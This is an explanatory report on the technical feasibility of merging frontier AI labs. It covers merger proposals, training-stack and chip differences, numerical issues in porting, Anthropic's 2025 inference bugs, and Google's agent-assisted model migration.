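# Merging rival AI labs: the technical feasibility of combining their teams, codebases and compute

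## What would have to be combined if rival AI labs merged?

A merger of AI labs would put two or more developers of the most capable general AI models under one organisation. These developers, known as frontier labs, include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Each has its own researchers, software and supply of specialised chips. People who propose a merger usually want to end a race between the labs or to bring powerful AI under shared control. Their proposals mostly leave open the engineering and organisational question of whether the labs' researchers, software and chips could be made to work together.

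### Proposals so far

The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reports that in October 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described to employees three ways the industry might handle superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In one, an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency would enforce safety rules on labs that stay separate. Altman called another the "Demis plan", after Demis Hassabis, the DeepMind co-founder who years ago suggested a CERN for AI, modelled on the European physics laboratory. The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026) says that under this plan the main labs would merge, or channel their research through one consortium, and the consortium would supply models to the participating countries. In the third, the "Eliezer plan", named after the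 AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, one company pulls so far ahead that it can "melt everyone else's GPUs", meaning deprive its rivals of chips. Altman called the third path terrible and leaned towards the international body.

The name "Demis plan" is a little misleading because Hassabis's proposal of July 2026 was much looser, as the Chinese technology site Huxiu pointed out in *奥特曼内部讲话曝光* (2026). He proposed a standards body to which labs would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Neither Google nor Anthropic has agreed to merge. Altman wants OpenAI to choose a path within a year, but also told staff that the company must not lose ground to competitors in the meantime. His remarks are known only second-hand, from two people who knew what he had said. Huxiu accepts that cooperation is technically possible and then discusses who would lead it.

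In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. The typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", with details left to case-by-case agreements. According to a New Yorker passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*, Dario Amodei, then a senior figure at OpenAI and now head of Anthropic, put this clause at the top of a ranked list of safety demands, then discovered that a deal with Microsoft gave Microsoft the power to block mergers. Altman does not remember the confrontation that followed. Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI no longer promises to step aside. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which replaced the promise, mentions only periods in which OpenAI may need to collaborate with "other AGI efforts"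 before going further. The original promise was always vague about what "assisting" would involve technically, which could have meant lending chips, sending researchers or handing over a model.

The closest rival labs have come to merging was a weekend of talks between OpenAI and Anthropic in November 2023. Palazzolo's *OpenAI's Board Approached Anthropic About Merger* reported that OpenAI's board fired Altman and then approached Amodei about combining the two companies. Amodei declined both the merger and the offer of Altman's job, according to TechCentral's *OpenAI board 'approached Anthropic CEO about merger'* (2023). Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who sat on the board, testified about the talks under oath two years later. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he could not say which side made the first contact. He recalled that Anthropic's leaders were excited but raised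 "practical obstacles" that ended the talks "extremely briefly" after they began, though he did not know what the obstacles were. Marketing AI Institute guessed that they were the two companies' investor agreements. Nobody has reported that engineers looked at the other side's systems, so the episode is poor evidence either way on whether the labs could have been combined.

### How a frontier model is made

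A language model is a very large mathematical function. Its architecture (the layout of the calculation) and its weights (adjustable numbers) determine what it does. A tokenizer splits the text it receives into words and parts of words, called tokens, and labs use different tokenizers.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If the token that actually follows had probability p, the error is −log p, which is zero when p = 1 and grows as p shrinks. The training software averages this error over a batch of millions of tokens, calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce it, adjusts all the weights slightly, and repeats the process with the next batch.

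A common rule of thumb is that training a model takes 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. For each weight and token, about two operations go to making the prediction and about four to working out the corrections. Training a hypothetical model with 400 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens, about the size of a large model from 2024, would therefore take 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. If each accelerator, a chip built for the arithmetic of neural networks, sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, training on 20,000 of them would take about 52 days.

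Those 20,000 chips have to work together. The weights alone take up 800 gigabytes at two bytes each, which is more than one accelerator's memory holds, and training needs several times as much again for intermediate quantities. Engineers therefore split the model across a group of chips, make many such groups, and give each group a different slice of the batch. All the groups combine their corrections before the next step. With 16 million tokens in a batch, a step happens about every five seconds for 52 days. Chips fail during that time, so the software regularly saves the state of the run, which is called checkpointing.

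The training stack is all the software researchers use to train a model on their chips. Its top layer is a framework, the library researchers use to write the model. Below it, a compiler turns the model's code into instructions for the chip. Kernels are small programs, tuned to one type of chip, that carry out single operations such as a matrix multiplication. Other parts of the stack load data, save checkpoints and assign jobs to machines.

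Pretraining is followed by reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and the software adjusts it according to how well it did. If the task is to fix a bug, the model might produce sixteen attempts, and an automatic grader runs the program's tests on each. The software then makes the steps in the better attempts more probable and those in the worse attempts less so, often in proportion to how far each score is from the average. Unlike pretraining, RL requires a large stock of tasks, reliable graders, and sealed-off computers in which a model can run code safely. It also mixes two kinds of work, generating attempts and updating the weights. These may run on separate sets of chips, in which case the lab has to keep copying the new weights to the chips that generate attempts.

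Inference is running a trained model to produce outputs. Customers pay for it, and the lab uses it to generate attempts for RL training and to test new models. Each copy of a model can answer requests without waiting for the other copies, so a lab can spread inference across distant data centres far more easily than a pretraining run.

### What a lab consists of

A merger of frontier labs would have to combine their people, code, chips, data and weights, which depend on one another. A file of weights is unusable without the code for its architecture and the tokenizer it was trained with. Kernels are written for one type of chip and may run badly or not at all on another. The data includes the raw text, the filters used to select it, and the RL tasks and graders built around the lab's own tools. Some of what makes a training run succeed is tacit knowledge, which people use but have not written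 down, such as which fluctuations in the error curve are harmless.

The labs' holdings differ a good deal, as the table shows for December 2026. GPUs are the general-purpose AI chips that Nvidia dominates. TPUs are Google's own accelerators, and Trainium is Amazon's. PyTorch and JAX are machine-learning frameworks that began at Meta and Google, respectively.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
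|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Several thousand | Several thousand | Several thousand |
| Main accelerators | Nvidia GPUs | Google TPUs, Amazon Trainium, Nvidia GPUs | Google TPUs |
| Known frameworks | PyTorch | No full public account | JAX |
| Owner of the data centres | Mostly partners, among them Microsoft and Oracle | Mostly cloud companies, among them Amazon and Google | Google |
| Current top model | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 | Gemini 4 |
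| Top model's weights, training data and in-house training code | Not public | Not public | Not public |

Google DeepMind differs from OpenAI and Anthropic in that its parent designs the chips, develops the framework and owns the buildings. A merger that included it would first have to separate the lab from Google or else put the other labs inside Google. OpenAI and Anthropic would bring staff, code and supply contracts, but a merged lab would not necessarily control the chips those contracts cover. The hardware is also still changing. The Information has reported talks between Anthropic and Samsung about manufacturing a custom chip.

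The last row matters most to outsiders judging feasibility. The labs have published fragments of their software and descriptions of older systems, but an outsider cannot compare the code that trains GPT-6.2 Astra with the code that trains Gemini 4. Engineers from both labs would have to do that, and rivals do not normally show each other their code.

### Four depths of merger

"Merging the labs" can mean four levels of integration: common oversight under a joint rulebook, pooled compute, shared research, and a single model programme. Each level usually builds on the ones before it, but two labs could share research without pooling their compute.

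Under common oversight, the labs stay separate companies with separate systems, and a shared body checks what they do. The technical requirements are modest. Evaluators need access to models before release, tests that run the same way on every lab's models, and a common format for reporting incidents. If the rules depend on the size of a training run, they also need a way to count operations that gives comparable results on different chips. Such oversight is already close. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are preparing a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which Huxiu expected at the end of 2026 or early in 2027 and which would support independent evaluators working inside the labs. The founders still disagree over whether the authority should test models itself or leave that to others. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, have since gone further, with a proposal that would still leave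 each lab's code separate. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they want a joint ceiling on the intelligence of future systems, which the labs would raise in stages and only once the right protections were in place.

To pool compute, the labs would put their accelerators into a common fleet and share time on it. They would need a shared system for scheduling and accounting, strong isolation between one lab's jobs and another's, and software that runs on whatever chip a job receives. Lending a whole cluster for a month is fairly simple. Copying the invented model's 800 gigabytes of weights over a link of 100 gigabits a second takes 64 seconds, and copying ten petabytes of training data would take about nine days. Running one pretraining job across two labs' sites is harder. If the sites had to exchange a full set of corrections,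 also 800 gigabytes, at every five-second step, the chips would spend most of their time waiting for the same link. Faster links and training methods that synchronise less often would help, but a pooled fleet would not automatically work as one big computer.

Shared research means that staff can read each other's code and results and work on common problems, while each lab goes on making its own models. Giving staff access to files is easier than reproducing the results. Suppose one team finds a change to the architecture that reduces pretraining error by one per cent. A second team with a different framework, chips and tokenizer has to rewrite the change and run the experiment again. It must compare the results carefully, because the average error per token depends on how the tokenizer divides the text. If the gain disappears, the team must work out whether the idea depends on the first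 lab's setup or the rewrite contains a mistake. Shared research therefore needs common tests, records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat an experiment, and people who can explain what the records leave out. It also exposes each lab's secrets to many more people.

In a full merger, the labs would run a single model programme, with one plan, one next model, and one set of choices about architecture, tokenizer, data and chips. They could not combine their existing models by adding the weights together, because the weights in one model don't correspond to those in another. The merged lab would have to choose one lab's training stack or build a new one, then port to it whatever it wanted to keep from the rest. Porting means rewriting software so that it runs correctly and fast on a different chip or framework. Altman's "Demis plan" would involve a single programme of this kind if the labs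 really merged. If they only channelled their research through one body, it might amount to no more than shared research with a joint release at the end.

The most concrete published design for such a body is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which is presented as work in progress. It proposes that a group of governments contract development out to "one or more companies", pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, and ban frontier training elsewhere in the member countries. There would be little to merge if the contract went to one lab, but if it went to several, somebody would have to decide how their work fitted together, which is the hardest part and which the proposal does not go into.

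Forethought's safeguards also create engineering problems. The project's data centres would be spread across the founding countries, with half of the capacity in the United States, and every founder's leadership would have kill switches. This helps to stop one country from seizing the project, but spreading out the chips makes the much larger training runs harder, since these are easiest when the chips are close together. The weights would be encrypted and split among the founders, and unlocking them would require the consent of two thirds, or six of the nine countries suggested. Forethought proposes this only "if technically feasible", and it may not be, because the chips need continuous access to the weights in usable form. A model in training changes its weights every few seconds, and a model in service uses them for every token.

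## Why can one lab's training code not simply run on another lab's chips?

Since October 2026, developers have been able to move many PyTorch models from an Nvidia GPU to a Google TPU by changing one word of code. The model will run, but often much more slowly than the chip allows. A frontier lab needs the chip's full speed on thousands of chips at once, so its engineers fit the code to one type of chip and network. They also fit parts of the model's design to that hardware.

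### One training step on two systems

On a TPU system, a researcher usually writes the model in JAX. JAX runs the Python code once with placeholders instead of data, records every operation in a graph, and adds the operations that calculate the corrections to the weights. Google Cloud's *Building production AI on Cloud TPUs with JAX* describes the next stages. Google's compiler, XLA, first translates the graph into a form that does not depend on the chip. At this stage it also fuses operations. For example, it can combine a multiplication with the addition that follows it, so the chip does not have to write the intermediate result to memory and read it back. XLA then produces a lower-level version specific to the chip and turns that into machine code. For a TPU, this code consists of long packets of instructions that the chip carries out together.

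XLA also arranges the communication between chips. The researcher adds notes to the code on how to divide the large arrays, and XLA works out what each chip has to send and when. Normally every chip runs the same program on its own share of the data. *TorchTPU* (Basile, Ko and colleagues, 2026) explains that each TPU links directly to its neighbours in a torus, a two- or three-dimensional grid whose opposite edges connect. Google connects its Ironwood TPUs this way in groups of up to 9,216.

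On an Nvidia system, the researcher usually writes in PyTorch, which by default carries out each operation as soon as Python reaches it. For each operation, PyTorch launches a kernel that comes from Nvidia's libraries or that the lab's engineers wrote in CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. A fast matrix kernel cuts the matrices into tiles that fit the GPU's small on-chip memory, and fetches the next tile while the arithmetic units work on the previous one. The best tile size depends on the chip, so engineers often have to retune kernels even for a new generation of Nvidia GPUs. Each GPU normally has its own process, which exchanges data with the others through explicit calls to a communication library. In Nvidia's large racks, a switched network called NVLink connects 72 GPUs, and each can send about 900 gigabytes a second within the rack but only 50 to 100 gigabytes a second between racks.

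| Layer | TPU system | Nvidia system | What a port can keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model code | JAX | PyTorch | The mathematics, and often the code, since both frameworks now run on both chips |
| Compiler | XLA | torch.compile, which is optional | The early stages, such as fusion |
| Custom kernels | Pallas, an extension of JAX | CUDA | The algorithm, but not the tuning |
| Communication | Mostly inserted by XLA | Mostly explicit calls | The plan for splitting the model, if it suits the new network |
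| Network | Torus of up to thousands of chips | Fast racks of 72, slower links between them | Nothing |

Some differences are hard to see in the code. In PyTorch programs, one process often does a little extra work, such as keeping a log for the others. This is harmless on GPUs, but XLA works best when every chip runs an identical program. Basile and colleagues say that developers using Google's earlier PyTorch software for TPUs had to find and remove these extra steps by hand.

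A model's shape can also make it run slower on another lab's chips. Language models use attention, which relates each token to earlier ones and is split into parallel "heads" of a fixed width. Basile and colleagues often see models with heads 64 numbers wide, but current TPUs multiply matrices most efficiently at widths of 128 or 256. A lab can choose a better width for its next model. Changing the width of a finished model would alter the calculation its weights were trained for, so a lab porting an existing model will usually keep the slower width.

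Google argues that relying on its compiler, XLA, makes new research easier to run. When researchers invent a new kind of layer, XLA can often produce fast code for it at once, while a lab that depends on hand-written kernels has to wait for someone to write one. Google has an interest in making that argument, and its own documentation also describes a trend towards hand-written code. Engineers have begun to write "megakernels", which put most or all of one model's forward pass into a single hand-tuned program. On GPUs, this has raised inference throughput by more than 22% in some cases. The code a lab has worked hardest on is therefore likely to be the least portable.

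### Splitting a model across chips

Engineers have four main ways to divide a training run, and large runs combine several of them.

In data parallelism, described in the previous section, every group of chips has a full copy of the model. If the invented model with 400 billion weights is trained on 20,000 chips and 64 of them share each copy, each chip holds 12.5 gigabytes of corrections and has to send about twice that to combine them with the other groups' corrections. Sending that much at 50 gigabytes a second takes half a second of each five-second step, and much of it can happen while the chips are still calculating. Data parallelism therefore works reasonably well over the slower network between racks.

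Tensor parallelism splits the matrices inside each layer across chips, which must combine their partial results before continuing. Suppose a model represents each token by 16,384 numbers, and eight chips process 8,192 tokens together. The forward arithmetic for one layer takes about 17 milliseconds. The chips must also exchange results twice per layer, which takes about 1 millisecond in total over NVLink and about 19 over the 50-gigabyte-per-second network. Code that works well inside a rack would therefore leave the chips waiting more than half the time if they sat in different racks.

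Pipeline parallelism gives each group of chips a block of consecutive layers. The groups pass on results only at the borders between blocks, which suits slow links, but the later groups sit idle at the start of a step and the earlier ones at the end of the forward pass. In the simplest schedule, with p stages and a batch cut into m portions, each chip is idle for (p − 1)/(m + p − 1) of the time. In the invented run, each copy of the model receives about 51,000 tokens per step. With eight stages and six portions of about 8,500 tokens, chips would be idle 54% of the time. Using 25 portions of about 2,000 tokens would reduce this to 22%, but smaller portions can make each matrix multiplication less efficient. Engineers can also use a schedule with less idle time or enlarge the batch, though a larger batch changes how the model learns.

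Some models contain many sub-networks, called experts, and each token uses only a few of them. Expert parallelism puts the experts on different chips, so every chip may need to send tokens to every other. NVLink's switches connect any two GPUs in a rack directly. In a torus of 16 × 16 × 16 chips, a message between two random chips crosses 12 links on average, and other messages compete for the same links. But the torus lets thousands of chips communicate without leaving the fast network.

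Moving a training run from TPUs to GPUs can therefore force engineers to redesign it. A plan that spreads each layer over 256 neighbouring TPUs does not fit in a rack of 72 GPUs. The engineers might split each layer across fewer chips and add a pipeline, which changes how much memory each chip needs and how large the portions of the batch can be. For a mixture-of-experts model, they might limit how many racks each token can be sent to. This restricts which experts a token can use, so the ported run would train a slightly different model.

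### Why two correct versions give different numbers

During training, chips store most numbers with limited precision. A common 16-bit format, bf16, keeps about eight significant binary digits. Between 256 and 512 it can represent only even whole numbers, so 256 + 1 rounds back to 256. Adding 1 twice therefore gives (256 + 1) + 1 = 256, but adding the two 1s first gives 256 + (1 + 1) = 258. Both answers follow the format's rules. Kernels usually compute long sums in 32 bits, where the errors are much smaller, but the order still affects the last digits. A different tile size, number of chips or network route changes that order.

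Rounding errors do not always cancel. Near 1, the gap between neighbouring bf16 numbers is about 0.008, so an update of 0.001 to a weight of 1 is rounded away, however often the software repeats it. *Why Stochastic Rounding is Essential for Modern Generative AI* (Weinmeister, 2025) describes a remedy from the early days of computing, which is to round up or down at random, with a probability that depends on the remainder. The weight then moves by the full 0.008 about one time in eight, which is right on average. A lab that relies on this method needs the new chip to support it, or has to keep the weights in a more precise format, which takes more memory.

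Eight-bit and four-bit formats make the problem harder, because they cover such a small range that groups of numbers need a shared scale factor. Nvidia's four-bit format uses one factor for every 16 numbers, while a common industry format uses one for every 32. A training recipe tuned to Nvidia's format may behave differently with the other.

Small differences grow during training. A correction that differs in its last digit slightly changes a weight, which changes the next correction, and after many steps two runs can have quite different weights even if the models are equally good. The differences grow faster when two experts have almost the same score for a token, because a rounding error can then send the token to the other expert, which changes the results far more than rounding alone.

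Reinforcement learning is especially vulnerable to small numerical differences between chips, because one set of chips may generate the attempts and another may update the weights. The training software often recalculates how probable each attempt was. If its log-probability for every token is 0.001 lower than the inference software's, the gap adds up to 10 over an attempt of 10,000 tokens, and the two probabilities for the whole attempt differ by a factor of about 22,000. Random errors would mostly cancel, so the gap builds up like this only if the difference between the chips is consistent.

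Engineers therefore can't test a port by checking that every digit matches. They usually begin with single operations, running both versions on the same inputs and comparing the results with a slow, high-precision calculation. Then they load the same weights into both complete models and compare the predictions and corrections on one batch. Finally, they do several short training runs on each chip, with different random starting points. If the results differ no more between chips than between runs on the same chip, the port is probably sound.

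These comparisons only work if both runs read the same data in the same order. Google Cloud's documentation gives an example from PaLM, a Google language model whose error sometimes jumped during training. The engineers went back to a saved checkpoint, removed the batches that had preceded the jump and continued, which worked only because they could reproduce the run exactly. Even careful tests can miss a slight bias, which may show up only after weeks, and a lab would hardly occupy 20,000 chips for another 52 days just to check a port.

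### Anthropic's three bugs

Anthropic already serves its Claude models on Trainium, Nvidia GPUs and TPUs, with separate optimisations for each, and aims for the same quality on all of them. In August and early September 2025, some users received noticeably worse answers, which Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traced to three overlapping bugs.

The first bug, which had nothing to do with the type of chip, began on 5 August, when a routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for an upcoming version that could read a million tokens at once. It affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests until 29 August, when a routine change to Anthropic's load balancing made it much worse. The share peaked at 16% during a single hour on 31 August (InfoQ, 2025). About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong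 server, and later messages in the same conversation tended to go there too. The share peaked at only 0.18% on Amazon's Bedrock service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI.

On 25 August, Anthropic misconfigured some of its TPU servers. A speed optimisation then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so some English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters and some code contained syntax errors. The problem affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August, and Sonnet 4 until Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

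The remaining bug came from the rounding problem described above. When Claude picks its next token, the software considers only the most probable candidates, such as those whose probabilities add up to 0.99. To find them, it has to sort a long list spread over tens of chips. Exact sorting is slow on TPUs, so Anthropic used an approximate operation that was supposed to make mistakes only among the least probable candidates. The model calculated probabilities in bf16, but the TPU's vector units work in 32 bits, so XLA converted some operations to 32 bits to save time. As a result, different parts of the program got different results for which token was the most probable, and sometimes the software left that token out of the candidates altogether.

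Anthropic had noticed tokens going missing in December 2024 and added a workaround. In late August 2025 its engineers rewrote the code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause. The workaround had been hiding a deeper fault, in which the approximate operation returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The fault appeared intermittently, depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. It affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks, and probably some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. Anthropic did not publish the share of requests affected by either TPU bug. It replaced the approximate operation with an exact one, which had become fast enough to use, and moved more of the calculation to 32 bits, which slightly reduced efficiency.

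Anthropic was slow to find the bugs partly because its tests were not sensitive enough, as Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules kept engineers from reading most of the conversations that would have helped. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but nobody connected them to that day's load-balancing change. The mix of hardware also made diagnosis harder, because each bug produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms. Anthropic has since written more sensitive tests and now runs them continuously on the systems that serve customers.

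A lab that used only TPUs could have had both TPU bugs, so mixing chips does not fully explain them. But mixing chips gave Anthropic more chip-specific code in which to make mistakes, and made the evidence of those mistakes more confusing. A drop in quality can also have causes unrelated to hardware. When users complained again in 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributed the problem to three product changes and said the company had immediately ruled out the inference layer.

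The three bugs of 2025 occurred in inference and ended once Anthropic fixed the software. A similar bug in training could be harder to undo, because the errors would affect the model's weights and the lab might have to go back to an earlier checkpoint.

### Labs and software that already span several chips

Anthropic is also the best evidence that a frontier lab can work with several kinds of chip. Converge Digest's *What We Know About Anthropic’s Infrastructure Commitments So Far* (2026) reports that many of its peers use a less varied mix. Meta has installed TPUs too, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers*. Both companies could add a new chip to software they already knew. A merged lab would start with two or more complete stacks, and each engineer would know only the one from their former lab.

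The software for moving between chips improved a great deal in 2026. Google's first attempt to run PyTorch on TPUs, in 2020, compiled code slowly, required developers to mark by hand which parts to compile, and could not run operations one by one. Its replacement, TorchTPU, developed with Meta, became open source in October 2026. *Introducing TorchTPU* (2026) reports that the 5,000 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, run on it without further changes, and that some of Google's largest cloud customers use it for both training and inference. It also states that changing one word of code will not give peak speed, because a model's shapes, operations and division among chips may favour GPUs.

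Google has tested training with TorchTPU on up to 8,000 Ironwood chips, according to 智东西's *谷歌联手Meta奇袭英伟达，开源TorchTPU，给PyTorch代码搬家* (2026). With Qwen3-8B, a Chinese open model, TorchTPU used up to 52% of the chips' theoretical arithmetic capacity. That is a good result, but the model has only 8 billion weights, a fiftieth as many as the invented model, and is much easier to divide among chips.

The evidence for inference is stronger. SemiAnalysis' *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (2026) found that Ironwood delivered up to 50% better performance per dollar than Nvidia's B200 and B300 when running Qwen3.5, a model with 397 billion weights. However, this result required kernels and communication code tuned for TPUs. SemiAnalysis' *AI inference glossary* explains that popular inference programs can now reuse their model code and scheduling on TPUs, but the kernels remain specific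 to the chip.

Amazon released a similar package for its own chips, TorchNeuron, as a public beta in the same week as TorchTPU. *Introducing TorchNeuron* (Bshara, Hundt and colleagues, 2026) shows an ordinary training loop that needs one changed line to run on Trainium2 or Trainium3. Custom kernels must still use Amazon's own interface. A post on the Korean PyTorch forum, *AWS, Trainium을 CUDA처럼 PyTorch 장치로 쓰는 네이티브 백엔드 TorchNeuron 공개* (2026), adds that the compiler needs inputs of fixed size and recompiles for each new size, so developers should pad short inputs to a standard length. This is awkward for reinforcement learning, where one attempt may be many times longer than another. Basile and colleagues named the same kind of recompilation as a main concern for TorchTPU. EconoTimes' *Amazon Plans TorchNeuron Beta to Bring PyTorch to Trainium Chips* (2026) reports that Amazon and Deepgram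 achieved their gains on Trainium2 after months of tuning.

Kernels may become more portable as well. TorchTPU lets engineers write them in Helion, a PyTorch language that also works on GPUs, and AI agents can do part of the rewriting and tuning. But no frontier lab has published a comparison of the same large training run on two types of chip, so outsiders do not know how much a port at that scale would reduce speed or model quality.

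## Should a merged lab run one training stack or several?

A merged lab could adopt one lab's training stack, keep them all, put a common layer above them, or build a new one. Porting a frontier lab's training code is slow and risky, so the choice depends heavily on how much of the porting AI can do. The most detailed public evidence on this comes from Google, which is using AI agents to move thousands of its models from one framework to another.

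### The four choices

| Choice | Main cost | Risk to runs in progress | Who has to relearn their tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt one lab's stack | Porting whatever is worth keeping from the other stack | Low, if runs finish on the stack they started on | Engineers from the other lab |
| Keep all the stacks | Doing much of the work twice, for as long as the stacks last | Almost none | Only people who change teams |
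| Put a common layer above them | Building the layer and updating it whenever a stack below it changes | Low, since existing runs can ignore the layer | Most researchers a little, kernel engineers hardly at all |
| Build a new stack | Writing everything again while maintaining the old stacks | Low, but the next model depends on untried software | Everyone |

The lab can make any of these choices without moving a training run that has already begun. To move one, engineers would have to convert the weights and the running averages that the training software keeps for each weight, then resume the data exactly where the run stopped. If the error later jumped, they would not know whether the conversion was the cause. Thirty days into a 52-day run, they would do better to let it finish on the old software. The bigger danger is that the people who know how to fix the run if it fails will be busy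 with the migration.

Adopting one lab's stack is the quickest way to get everyone onto the same tools. The best choice depends on the merged lab's chips, because a stack built for TPUs would waste much of a fleet made up mostly of Nvidia GPUs. The other stack would stay in use for a while, since customers would still be using models that run on it. Google's experience suggests that retiring an old stack can take many years. Most new development at Google now uses JAX, which dates from 2018, but *A Multi-agent AI System for Deep Learning Model Migration* (Nikolov, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports that thousands of models have yet to move from TensorFlow, an older Google framework.

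Keeping all the stacks takes almost no extra work on the first day, but the work grows over time. Each new kind of layer or monitoring tool needs a version for every stack, and teams have to repeat each other's experiments. The Airbus A380, which different sites designed in incompatible software, is a well-known example of the risk of leaving such differences in place.

A common layer would let researchers write a model once and run it on either stack. TorchTPU and TorchNeuron already do part of this for PyTorch code. Systems that hardly depend on the chip, such as those for submitting jobs and recording experiments, are the easiest to share. Model code is harder to share because researchers must either use only features that both stacks support or write exceptions for each. Hand-tuned kernels would stay below the layer and still need separate versions. The layer would also add another possible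 cause to check when a run slows down.

Engineers could design a new stack for all the merged lab's chips, and neither side would have to accept the other's tools. But the lab would have three stacks to maintain until the new one was ready. No frontier lab has published what its stack cost to build, so any cost estimate for a new one would be a guess. A rewrite makes most sense if the lab is about to change its hardware so much that neither old stack would suit the new chips.

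### Reasons to keep more than one

With two stacks, a bad compiler update or a faulty library stops only part of the lab's work. But the lab can move an important model to the other stack in an emergency only if engineers already maintain a working version of it there.

Two stacks also let a lab check results independently. If a change to the training algorithm brings the same gain after a second team rewrites it for different chips, the gain is unlikely to come from a rounding quirk or a compiler bug. The check is weaker if both teams use the same data and evaluation code, because a mistake in either could affect both results. Repeating the work also takes time, so a lab would probably reserve the check for changes it was about to use in a very large run.

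Chip makers have less power over a customer who can go elsewhere. The investment site inter.capital counts about $145 billion in disclosed computing commitments across the three kinds of chip Anthropic uses, and calls the mix "genuine supply optionality". Bargaining power is a good reason to support several kinds of chip, but a weaker reason to keep two complete stacks. A merged lab could drop one framework, one set of research tools and one checkpoint format and still maintain kernels for every chip it might want to buy.

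### How Google moves models from TensorFlow to JAX

A TensorFlow layer stores its own changing values, or state, while a JAX program has to pass them in and out explicitly. Many of Google's TensorFlow models also contain custom low-level operations with no direct equivalent in JAX. Nikolov and colleagues estimate that moving every model by hand would take hundreds of engineer-years. Rogers and Ranganathan (2026), in *Pioneering AI-assisted code migration*, put it at "hundreds (if not thousands)" for a large organisation.

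Google's system divides the migration among AI agents, which are language models that take an action, such as editing a file, and use the result to choose the next one. A planner starts with the main file of the model being migrated. Kythe, an ordinary code-analysis tool, lists what that file depends on. The planner then drafts a plan, requests any other files it needs and revises the draft. The plan starts with the parts that don't depend on any unmigrated code, then moves on to the parts that depend on them. Each step should need no more than a few hundred new lines of code and has a condition for judging whether it is complete.

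An orchestrator passes these steps to a coder in small groups and decides whether to retry, skip or abort when one fails. The coder writes the new code, builds it, runs tests and fixes what fails. Early versions often stopped before finishing, so the system now prompts the coder to check its work against the task. The coder also leaves a summary of its changes for the next coder.

The agents work from "playbooks", files of written instructions. Some cover Google's code repository and house style. Gemini wrote another, on small differences between the two frameworks, from official documentation. For YouTube, the team started with two models that people had already migrated. Supervised by an engineer, Gemini split the old and new code into matching pieces and summarised the rules that connected them.

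Frameworks also differ in default settings that never appear in the code. For example, a batch normalisation layer subtracts the average from a set of numbers and divides by √(v + ε), where v is their variance and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. By default, ε is 0.001 in TensorFlow but 0.00001 in Flax, the JAX library to which Google is moving its models. If v is 1, the two versions differ by only 0.05%, which an engineer could easily mistake for rounding. If v is 0.001, the Flax version's output is 41% larger. Both versions build and train without an error message, so an engineer who leaves out the setting when porting a model may not notice the mistake. Language models mostly use other forms of normalisation, but those defaults can differ too. For layer normalisation, ε is 0.00001 in PyTorch and 0.000001 in Flax.

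The paper's own sample of migrated code, which is only a short illustration, seems to contain a mistake that would not raise an error during training. The TensorFlow version discourages large weights by adding a penalty of 0.0001 times the sum of the squared weights in one layer. The JAX version halves the penalty per squared weight and applies it to every adjustable number in the model.

The most direct way to find such mistakes is an equivalence test, which compares the two versions on the same weights and input. Nikolov and colleagues began with these tests on small open-source models, but dropped them as the main measure for YouTube's models. Transferring the weights could be as hard as the migration itself, and the tests broke if the new code used different names. Small differences in the output also did not always mean there was an error. Coders still write and run their own equivalence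 tests, which help find other errors even when they don't fully pass.

Rogers and Ranganathan describe a stricter version, in which the system uses gradient ascent to search for the input on which the old and new layers disagree most, repeatedly changing the input in whichever direction increases the disagreement. For batch normalisation, this search could find the low-variance inputs that a random test would probably miss.

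The main measure became a checklist that people wrote for each model, with items such as "User embeddings are L2 normalized". A separate Gemini agent checked the new code against it without seeing the original code. This check shows whether parts are missing, but not whether the code is correct.

The team tested the system on six YouTube models, more than ten times each. All the code built. On average, the full system satisfied 78% of the checklist, compared with 40% for a single agent without a planner or the playbooks. On one of the largest models, with about 16,000 lines including dependencies, the scores were 65% and 9%, so even the full system left a lot for people to finish. The YouTube playbook accounted for much of the improvement, since the planner, orchestrator and coder averaged 59% without it.

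The headline speedup of 6.4 to 8 times comes from only two models. One had taken an expert about 16 hours to migrate by hand, and took about two hours to review and repair after the agents had migrated it. The other went from about 32 hours to five. For the small open-source models, experts estimated a speedup of only 1.7 times, because there was little manual work to save and someone still had to read the new code. The comparison is unfair to the agents in one respect, because they also wrote unit tests, which the human experts did not. However, the team may have built the YouTube playbook from the same two timed models, in which case the agents' instructions were based partly on the right answers.

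The 32 hours per model probably cover only part of a migration. Rogers and Ranganathan write that work that used to take several months now takes a few weeks. Even 5,000 models at that rate would take only about 90 engineer-years, well short of "hundreds".

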